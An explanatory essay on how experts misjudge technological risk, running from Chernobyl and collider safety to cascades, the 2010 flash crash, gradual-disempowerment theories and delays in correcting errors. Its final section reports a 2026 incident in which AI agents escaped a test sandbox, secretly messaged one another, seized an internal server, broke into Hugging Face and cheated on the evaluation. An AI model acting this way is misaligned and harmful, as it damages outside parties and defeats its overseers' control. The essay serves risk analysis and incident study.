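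The designers already knew about the flaw in the rods, which engineers had observed in 1983 while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The design organisation told other plants that it would restrict how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but never did. In 1986, Soviet officials put most of the blame for the Chernobyl accident on the operators, who had indeed left fewer rods in the core than the rules allowed. A group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency accepted this at first, but in 1992 it gave much more weight to the design and to the failure to act on what was known. The operators had no reason to think that the rule about rods was what kept the emergency button from causing an explosion. A clear instruction might have helped them where more research into reactor physics would not.

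Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of radiation sickness in the following months. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people in 1986. Thousands of people who were children at the time developed thyroid cancer, which doctors could usually treat. Estimates of the eventual death toll range from about 4,000 among the most exposed groups to several times that number across Europe. Engineers changed the rods and fuel in the other reactors of this type, and some of those reactors are still running. The land closest to the plant is still closed to ordinary settlement 40 years later.

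### The atmosphere that did not ignite

In 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether its heat could make the nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the fire would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became the head of Los Alamos, was worried enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview reproduced in John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. But according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and they still hadn't when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945.

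The best-known calculation is in LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the test. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. To be cautious, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy, and that each fusion released as much energy as possible. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays as they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes.

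The energy loss was greater than the energy gain at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain was lowest, at about 1.6, above 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to a few million. The hot region would also have to be at least 57 metres in radius, or the fastest particles would escape before passing on their energy. Heating that much air to 100 billion degrees would take more than a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb.

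The often-quoted figure of slightly less than one in three million comes from an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, not from LA-602, which did not calculate a probability. According to Bethe, Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. LA-602 ended by acknowledging that some more complicated form of burning was a distant possibility, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. The measurements showed that fusion was even less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

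Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left out one reaction. As Wiescher and Langanke point out, neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into carbon-14, which is radioactive, and by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled its share of the carbon in the air. This reaction could not have ignited the atmosphere, so leaving it out did not affect their answer.

No harm occurred, but any harm would have been irreversible, so the physicists had to do a calculation before the experiment. They also had an easier task than the designers of Castle Bravo, who needed to predict a yield and could miss in either direction. To show that the atmosphere was safe, the physicists only had to overestimate every danger and find that the fire still went out. Their success does not prove that such experts are reliable. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the same group thought it might be very easy to ignite liquid deuterium, another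 form of hydrogen, with an atomic bomb, but it proved very difficult.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

When a safety report states that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, it means one in a billion if its reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take the other possibility into account. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

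P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The first part of the sum is still almost exactly one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

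This result depends on how likely the disaster would be if the argument failed, which is the number people know least about. With the other two numbers unchanged, the total varies like this:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

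Published research gives some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They regard this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many mistakes never lead to a retraction. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results, mostly slips in rounding or copying. None of these figures comes from safety reports, whose writers may be more careful or more eager to reach a particular answer.

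The main example is RHIC, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Before it started up, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. Physicists put the risk at less than two in a billion per year, in an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, which is more than a million times the risk they had calculated. Five years after RHIC started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not imply that the danger is real.

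*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would make a dangerous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. No one can be that confident of having made no mistake. The written case for the collider's safety was stronger than this number because it rested on three arguments. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case those made naturally by cosmic rays would already have done damage. And if they were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 percent chance of being flawed and the three were independent, the chance that all of them were flawed would be one in a million. They share some physics, so the real figure is higher.

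One objection to the formula is that a mistake could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than stated. That is true of an estimate of 30 percent, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that nothing suggests how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This reply makes the method depend on a plausible mechanism for the harm, which the formula cannot supply.

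For AI, the formula affects claims of safety more than warnings of danger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities of disaster people give for AI are far from tiny. If someone estimates 10 percent, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed hardly changes the total. But if a developer calculates that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the main remaining concern is that the calculation is wrong.

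In January 1974, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that the odds of a significant meltdown were less than one in a million, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023). The estimate came from 60 person-years of work on how failures among some 20,000 safety components might combine. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the cables below a control room at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and in 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The early estimates were much too optimistic, but the method was useful. As engineers used better data and regulators acted on the results, the rate of failures at nuclear plants, most of them small, fell by more than three quarters.

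Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument might also be flawed. Their paper probably contains at least one mistake, since it attributes most of Castle Bravo's energy to lithium-7. The example still supports their argument, because it only has to show that capable physicists made a serious error when they knew the stakes were high.

### Why memorable cases cannot give a rate

People remember Castle Bravo, the ozone hole and Chernobyl because they went wrong, so these cases cannot show how often experts miss something important. To find out, someone would need to list every comparable technology, including those that got little attention. The list would also include feared technologies that have so far caused no known disaster, such as the gene-splicing experiments that biologists paused in 1974. If 20 disasters of this kind came from 100 technologies, the rate would be 20 percent, and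 if they came from 10,000, it would be 0.2 percent.

The list of failures is also incomplete. Some harms probably have causes that nobody has identified, and others were discovered partly by chance. The British Antarctic Survey, for example, had been measuring ozone since the 1950s without expecting to find a hole. The true number of failures could therefore be higher or lower than one would estimate from the famous cases.

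A short record without accidents is weak evidence about a technology's failure rate. Astral Codex Ten notes that because commercial nuclear power had no major accident in its first 15 years, the industry and its critics could each believe what they liked about the failure rate. For example, 100 reactor-years without a meltdown would still be just about compatible with an annual risk of 3 percent per reactor, because at that risk there would be a 5 percent chance of no meltdown.

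Human extinction would leave nobody to record it. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this gap in the record the *anthropic shadow*. If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in some long period, and the catastrophe killed everyone nine times out of ten, about 500 planets would escape it and 50 would survive it. Only 9 percent of the 550 planets still inhabited would have a catastrophe in their past. People on those planets who estimated the risk from their own history would think it far lower than 50 percent.

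Critics such as the philosopher Teruji Thomas (*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, 2024) deny that this biases our estimates. Suppose people who have survived ten periods began by thinking it equally likely that their planet was dangerous or perfectly safe. On the dangerous planets, the chance of surviving one period is 55 percent, so the chance of surviving ten is about a quarter of 1 percent. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, these people should now be almost certain that their planet is safe. Similarly, someone who has survived many rounds of Russian roulette with an unfamiliar gun would reasonably suspect that it was never loaded, even though she could not have observed her own death. Those who believe in the anthropic shadow answer that observers always find themselves alive, so survival alone should not change the odds.

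Philosophers still disagree about whether our own existence counts as evidence. If the critics are right, the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider argument was less serious than it seemed. The answer makes little difference for a new technology such as AI, because the anthropic shadow matters most for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other dangers with a record of millions of years, and AI has no such record. The shadow also hides only disasters that leave no observers. Ord and colleagues recommend checking an estimate of the risk of a huge disaster against the smaller, more common disasters it predicts, which people survive and can count.

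### Where the missing variable was

Experts can overlook a variable that matters little under ordinary conditions. The ozone models left out reactions that mattered most in extreme cold, and the emergency button at Chernobyl was dangerous when the reactor was running at low power with nearly all its rods withdrawn. Long experience under ordinary conditions had not revealed either problem. Castle Bravo may be similar, since its designers were using a new fuel, but the cause of their error is unknown. AI developers have the most reason to expect surprises when a model operates in an untested setting or at an untested scale.

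Slower development would not necessarily have revealed these variables. Manufacturers sold CFCs for about 40 years before anyone suspected that they could damage the ozone layer. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor did not change the rods or properly warn the operators, although they had more than two years to do so between the tests at Ignalina and the accident.

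## Failures that spread through connected systems

At Chernobyl, a design flaw caused an explosion only when combined with an unusual reactor state. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some technologies were bound to produce such combinations. He developed his theory after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. It began when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

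In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow classified technologies by two properties. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. *Tight coupling* means parts act on one another quickly and with little slack, leaving no time to intervene. An encyclopedia entry, also called *Normal Accidents*, describes two failures that together start a fire and silence the fire alarm. If the fire spreads slowly enough, people can still put it out. Perrow held that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody can stop, however careful the staff are. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

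He also argued that extra safety devices can cause new kinds of accidents, because each device adds parts that can interact. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Its rocket joints had a second rubber ring in case the first failed, but the first ring's failure led the second to fail too. Confidence in the backup had also contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather. Suppose each of two rings fails in one launch out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one launch out of 10,000. But if cold weather also disables both in one launch out of 1,000, the risk of losing both is about eleven times as high, and a third ring of the same kind would hardly lower it.

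### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others replied to Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as American air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. They called these *high-reliability organisations* and attributed their success to skilled staff, constant attention to small problems and a willingness to let the person on the spot decide. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

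The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls in a system where discipline, money and fear of disaster should have prevented accidents if they could do so anywhere. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. This set off alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

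Another case supports Perrow's point about backups. The Air Force kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a technical fault. In January 1968, one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the backup might itself have caused a false warning of war.

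Sagan thought his evidence favoured Perrow. However, nobody has ever detonated a nuclear weapon by accident, and as Leveson and colleagues point out, the near misses could show either that the Americans were lucky or that they had protected the weapons well. To tell which, one would need to know how many safeguards were still working in each near miss, as well as how many had failed.

Leveson and colleagues find faults in both theories. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet both have very low accident rates. Oil refineries and chemical plants have high rates, though they belong to an industry he rated as much safer. He admitted that he might have inferred some of his ratings from the accident records they were supposed to explain. Designers can also partly choose how tightly a system is coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers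 kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake in time. Engineers can often do more for safety by loosening the coupling or removing a hazard than by adding a backup.

The organisations that La Porte and his colleagues admired also had advantages that most others lack. They understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. In peacetime, when the researchers visited, a carrier's crew could postpone flights in bad weather. AI developers don't fully understand their models, and their technology changes quickly, so they cannot expect the same results from copying these organisations' habits. The high-reliability research, which began as an answer to Perrow's pessimism, therefore gives some support to slower development. Slow change also has drawbacks. When Leveson and colleagues wrote, air traffic control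 had hardly changed in 30 years, which they thought had kept accidents down but was leading to gridlock.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

A failure that causes further failures in connected parts is a *cascade*. Suppose each failure causes m others on average. The first one then leads to m more, those lead to m², and so on. Counting the first, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

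This formula also gives the number of neutrons in a pile with k below 1. If m is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and only the size of the system limits the expected damage.

| Failures each failure causes (m) | Expected total | Cascades that end after one or two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 56% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51% |
| 1.1 | Bounded only by the size of the system | 45% |

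The last column assumes that the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events. A system can look safe until shortly before it becomes unsafe. Suppose a company saves money by removing slack, for instance by holding fewer spare parts, and this raises m. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the average cascade only from 2 failures to 2.5, but an increase from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it from 10 to 100. Even at 0.99, about half of all incidents end after one or two failures, so most days look much as they did before. At an m of 1.1, about 18 percent of initial failures start a cascade that does not die out by itself.

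Measuring m directly is also difficult. If an engineer counted the failures directly caused by 100 earlier ones, the estimate of m would typically be off by about 0.1, which is too much to distinguish 0.9 from 1. The value of m can also change during the cascade. In a power grid, it rises if the remaining lines have to carry the load of those that have failed, and it falls if people disconnect the damaged part.

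Slower recovery near a fold is another possible warning. In the fold equation, 14 percent of a small disturbance remains after one unit of time when r is 0, compared with 83 percent when r is 0.38, just below the threshold. Each measurement therefore becomes more like the one before it, while the series as a whole varies more widely. But Fang and colleagues caution that this warning works mainly when a condition approaches a threshold slowly. It can fail when a random shock or the speed of change causes the tipping, and speed is the main concern with a fast-moving technology.

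### The flash crash of 2010

One cascade in financial markets was recorded almost second by second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the regulators of American share trading (the SEC) and futures markets. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces the report's summary.

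Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, but this time the program took 20 minutes.

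Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and do not hold large positions for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Their trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster in a self-reinforcing feedback loop. The program operated as if high volume meant the market could absorb more sales, but the volume came largely from the same contracts passing back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200. The price dropped by another 1.7 percent, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

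At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in E-minis for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders could still place or cancel orders during the halt, and that the exchange then held an auction to set a new starting price. Buyers returned, the price stabilised, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the plunge.

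Other safeguards made matters worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden price change so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause protected the firm but removed potential buyers of individual shares while orders to sell kept arriving. Some of these orders could be matched only with placeholder offers that no one had expected to be used, and shares sold for as little as a penny. The exchange's halt had stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas the firms' pauses removed one side of many trades. The effect of a pause in AI development that applied to only some companies would similarly depend on what the others did in the meantime.

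The flash crash did not require any part of the market to break down. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change when prices fell. They and the other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The trigger is still disputed. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, but it is doubtful that these orders caused it. Leveson and colleagues describe a similar accident without a broken part, in which the Mars Polar Lander's software registered the normal jolt of its unfolding legs as a landing and switched off the engines too early.

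The disturbance was enormous but mostly reversible. The companies whose shares had fallen still had the same factories and customers, and the exchanges had a record of every trade. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40, but an investor who had sold at half price could not undo the sale. According to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, regulators responded by banning the placeholder offers that November and limiting how far the price of a share may suddenly move. Whether a cascade's damage is permanent therefore depends less on its size than on whether it destroys something people cannot rebuild, or puts the system in a new state that hysteresis makes hard to leave.

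### Catastrophe by accumulation

The market recovered because buyers outside the cascade still had money and trusted the exchange. Some philosophers worry that AI could gradually weaken the things that normally help a society recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI might cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. In the *decisive* kind, a single superintelligent system with the wrong goal causes the catastrophe abruptly. In the *accumulative* kind, many smaller harms weaken society over the years until an event it could once have survived brings it down.

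She proposes a causal chain in which local disturbances spread through connected systems, amplify one another and finally push the whole past a threshold. Her illustration is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people riot and distrust the authorities too much to cooperate. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

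The early links in this chain have precedents, since fabricated videos and mass surveillance exist and power failures spread. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds. But most people had power again by the next morning, partly because France and Morocco helped to restart the grid, and there was no widespread unrest. A blackout on three continents would leave fewer neighbours able to help, so this case does not rule out her scenario. The figure for lost jobs is an assumption, though, and nobody has observed the later links, from unrest to worldwide war and permanent collapse, in a modern society.

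Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now far more connected, and points to COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread quickly, but weak evidence that such a crisis can cause permanent collapse, because the world economy shrank in 2020 and grew again in 2021.

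The main gap in Kasirzadeh's argument is her assumption that society loses its ability to correct itself as harms build up. Suppose AI adds 5 units of damage a year, and courts, markets and elections repair 20 percent of the existing damage each year. The damage then levels off at 25 units, or at 50 if the repair rate falls to 10 percent. Whether accumulation ends in catastrophe therefore depends on how quickly institutions repair harm, whether AI weakens them, and the threshold at which damage becomes catastrophic. Kasirzadeh does not estimate any of these. She leaves the threshold to other work and calls for simulations to test the hypothesis.

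Some repair seems likely because victims can sue, customers can leave a company that keeps losing their data, and voters tend to punish governments for high unemployment. In her scenario, a universal basic income fails to make up for the lost jobs because companies resist the necessary taxes, but a large enough majority of unemployed voters might overcome that resistance. But surveillance can make opposition dangerous, and markets do not correct harms to people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

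In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) divides a related argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact to make the total much worse than their sum, and the total will be large enough to be a catastrophe. He assumes that power remains divided among many people and institutions, and that change is slow enough for people to respond. He leaves out benefits such as better defences against cyberattacks because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong. This is a reasonable way to find dangers that deserve attention, but it cannot show how likely they are.

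### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence over society, even without a sudden shock or an AI system that seeks power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition will favour the companies and governments that replace people. A state that depends on taxes from automated companies has less reason to respond to its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Eventually, people might no longer have the means to reverse the process.

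Machines have replaced human labour in particular tasks for more than two centuries, but people have usually found other work that machines could not do. The argument depends on AI leaving too little of such work. Its claim about governments is easier to compare with experience, because states funded by oil also depend less on their citizens' taxes. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to make governments less democratic. But in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, studying countries over much longer periods, found that oil did not generally have this effect. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one.

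Pensioners are another reason for doubt. They do little paid work, yet politicians take great care not to offend them, because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that even an oil state needs people to run its police and army. If AI did those jobs too, a government could ignore an election without fearing that its staff would refuse to obey. Citizens would therefore have to protect their position while the state still needed them, when little harm had happened and many voters would see no reason to act.

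## Noticing and correcting an error in time

Voters who see no reason to act while they still can are caught in the dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology*. Once people know what harm a technology does, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of the car, whose most serious problem, a British royal commission thought early in the twentieth century, was the dust it threw up from unsurfaced roads. By the time people began to worry about smog, they had built suburbs where hardly anyone could manage without driving.

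Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem, so he advised decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes and to prefer technologies whose mistakes show up early and cost little to correct. This advice counts against anything that takes a long time to build. If a power station takes ten years, a company may have started several more before it discovers a design flaw in the first.

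The dilemma has exceptions. Industry gave up CFCs fairly quickly, even after half a century of use, because chemists found substitutes. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999, so ignorance was not the main obstacle to acting.

### What a delay does

A simple equation shows how a late response can fail:

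dx/dt = a·x(t) − c·x(t − T)

Here x is the size of an error, a is the rate at which it grows if uncorrected, and c is the strength of the correction. The correction depends on the error's size a time T earlier, because people need that long to notice the error, understand it and act.

If c is smaller than a, the correction is too weak and the error keeps growing. If c is much larger than a, people overcorrect. They go on pushing against an error that has already gone and so create one in the opposite direction, like someone in a shower with slow pipes who keeps swinging between too hot and too cold. Some strengths in between do work, but the longer the delay, the fewer there are. For an error that doubles every four months, the range is:

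| Delay T | Strengths of correction that work |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 to 8.4 times a |
| 2 months | 1 to 3.9 times a |
| 4 months | 1 to 1.7 times a |
| 5 months | 1 to 1.2 times a |
| 6 months | None |

The range disappears when aT reaches 1. Since the doubling time is ln(2)/a, the delay has to be shorter than 1/ln(2), or about 1.44, doubling times. With a longer delay, no amount of effort will stabilise the system. The limit is just under six months in this example, and it would be eleven and a half months if the error doubled every eight months. Halving the speed of growth therefore helps as much as halving the delay, provided the slowdown does not also delay the correction.

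The equation is an illustration, not a model of AI. The length of the tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every four months, but this measures capability, and nobody has shown that errors grow at the same rate. Correction is also often more abrupt than in the equation. A company that finds a dangerous program can switch it off completely, in which case the delay matters only because of the harm done before the shutdown. The equation is a better fit for problems that people have to keep countering, such as fraud.

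### Warning signs near a threshold

A slower response could still be in time if something warned people before the harm began. The slow recovery of systems near a fold could provide that warning. Suppose random shocks of constant strength σ keep hitting a system whose recovery rate is λ. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the resting state, is then σ²/(2λ), and the correlation between two measurements one unit of time apart is exp(−λ).

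| Recovery rate λ | Time for a disturbance to halve | Correlation | Variance, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 10 |

When the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the typical swing becomes about three times as wide. But slow recovery also makes the variance harder to measure, because each measurement largely repeats the one before. At a recovery rate of 0.1, a hundred measurements taken one unit apart give only about as much information about the variance as ten independent ones. The variance can also rise without any change in the recovery rate. For example, it quadruples if the shocks become twice as strong. Stronger shocks don't change the correlation between successive measurements, so researchers look for the variance and the correlation to rise together.

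The signals have worked in experiments in which researchers controlled the approach to the threshold. In 2012, Lei Dai and colleagues tested them on yeast cells, which break down sugar together and die out if there are too few of them. As the researchers diluted the yeast more heavily, its numbers fluctuated more widely and recovered more slowly before the population collapsed. In an experiment published in 2017, Michael Pace and colleagues gradually added nutrients to a lake and stopped when the indicators passed limits they had set in advance. They stopped early enough that the growth of algae soon subsided, whereas a second lake that kept receiving nutrients had a large bloom.

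The evidence that these indicators work is much weaker outside experiments. In 2023, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues applied several indicators to plankton data from lakes around the world and found that most did no better than chance. Few of the abrupt changes in those lakes were of the kind the theory describes. Fang and colleagues studied the Atlantic circulation that carries heat north. They found that both variance and correlation had risen in temperature and salinity records from 1900 to 2020, which suggests that the circulation has become less stable. However, scientists have measured the circulation itself continuously only since 2004, and the older temperature records come from far fewer measurements, which alone can change the variance.

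False alarms are a serious problem when real thresholds are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are approaching a threshold, and a test detects 80 percent of these but also goes off for 10 percent of the others. It gives 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that studying past collapses can hide this problem. A system that happens to jump to a new state by chance often shows rising variance and correlation beforehand, even though its stability has not changed. A researcher who examines only systems that collapsed will therefore overestimate how reliable the signals are.

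The signals can also fail to appear, since a large shock can tip a system that was still recovering quickly. In 2010, Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found no warning in Greenland ice before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age and concluded that random shocks had caused the warmings. Later researchers, however, have found signs in faster fluctuations. In rate-induced tipping, the system is no longer near a resting state, so its recovery rate may be of little use for predicting what comes next. Fang and colleagues describe two signals that depend less on slow recovery. Extreme values in one direction can become more frequent, or the system can show *flickering*, in which it briefly visits the new state before settling there. Neither signal has time to appear if the first large shock tips the system.

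These methods are hard to apply to AI because they need many measurements of one system near a resting state, and developers replace their models every few months. For now, developers have to rely on simpler warnings, such as a rising rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI found this kind of warning in its records in 2026, but only after the incident it might have prevented.

### From the first sign to the response

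That July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards turned off. AI agents running on these models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report give dates for each stage of the incident. Anthropic announced a separate series of breaches in the same month.

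| Event | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents that should have worked separately start leaving one another messages | 12 May | Late May, by one team | 26 August |
| OpenAI: agents take control of an internal software server | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, takeover recognised on 5 July | 26 August |
| OpenAI: agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
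| Anthropic: models breach outside organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

OpenAI took 69 days from the first message to discover that its agents had attacked another company. For most of that time, someone had already seen a sign of trouble. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The alert of 27 June came a day after the agents took over the server. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI removed their access and resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not realised that the agents were communicating, or what that implied.

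OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed warnings and failed to act on them. Better alarms would have helped only a little, because T also includes the time people need to interpret an alarm and decide to stop something useful. OpenAI has since promised to centralise its incident response, which addresses this part of the delay.

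When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI still did not suspect its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. An alert about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems finally led to the discovery on 19 July. If the agents had stayed away from those systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server and might have made the connection themselves.

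The doubling time that matters is that of the error itself, which may be hours or days for an attack by AI agents. OpenAI discovered the link nine days after the intrusion began. That is a short time compared with a capability that doubles every four months, but the agents worked much faster. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and that they found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. If an intrusion doubled its reach every day, the equation would give a time limit of about 35 hours for the response.

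Some of the detection and response worked. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first announcement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies connected their investigations. Hugging Face did not depend on OpenAI's alarms, so it could detect the activity even though those alarms failed. Once OpenAI understood the incident, it informed Hugging Face and stopped the test on the same day. It ended all training and use of the research model by 25 July, but found and shut down another version from the same family four days later. It published a detailed report within six weeks of discovering the link and says that the incident did not affect its customers' data. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Most of the damage was repairable because the companies could rebuild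 servers and replace stolen passwords.

OpenAI also let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days, as described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). But OpenAI had defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, so the account of the missed signals in May and June comes mainly from the company's own report. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident, including whether training had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work, could take weeks or months. A company that keeps training during that time may build the same fault into its next model.

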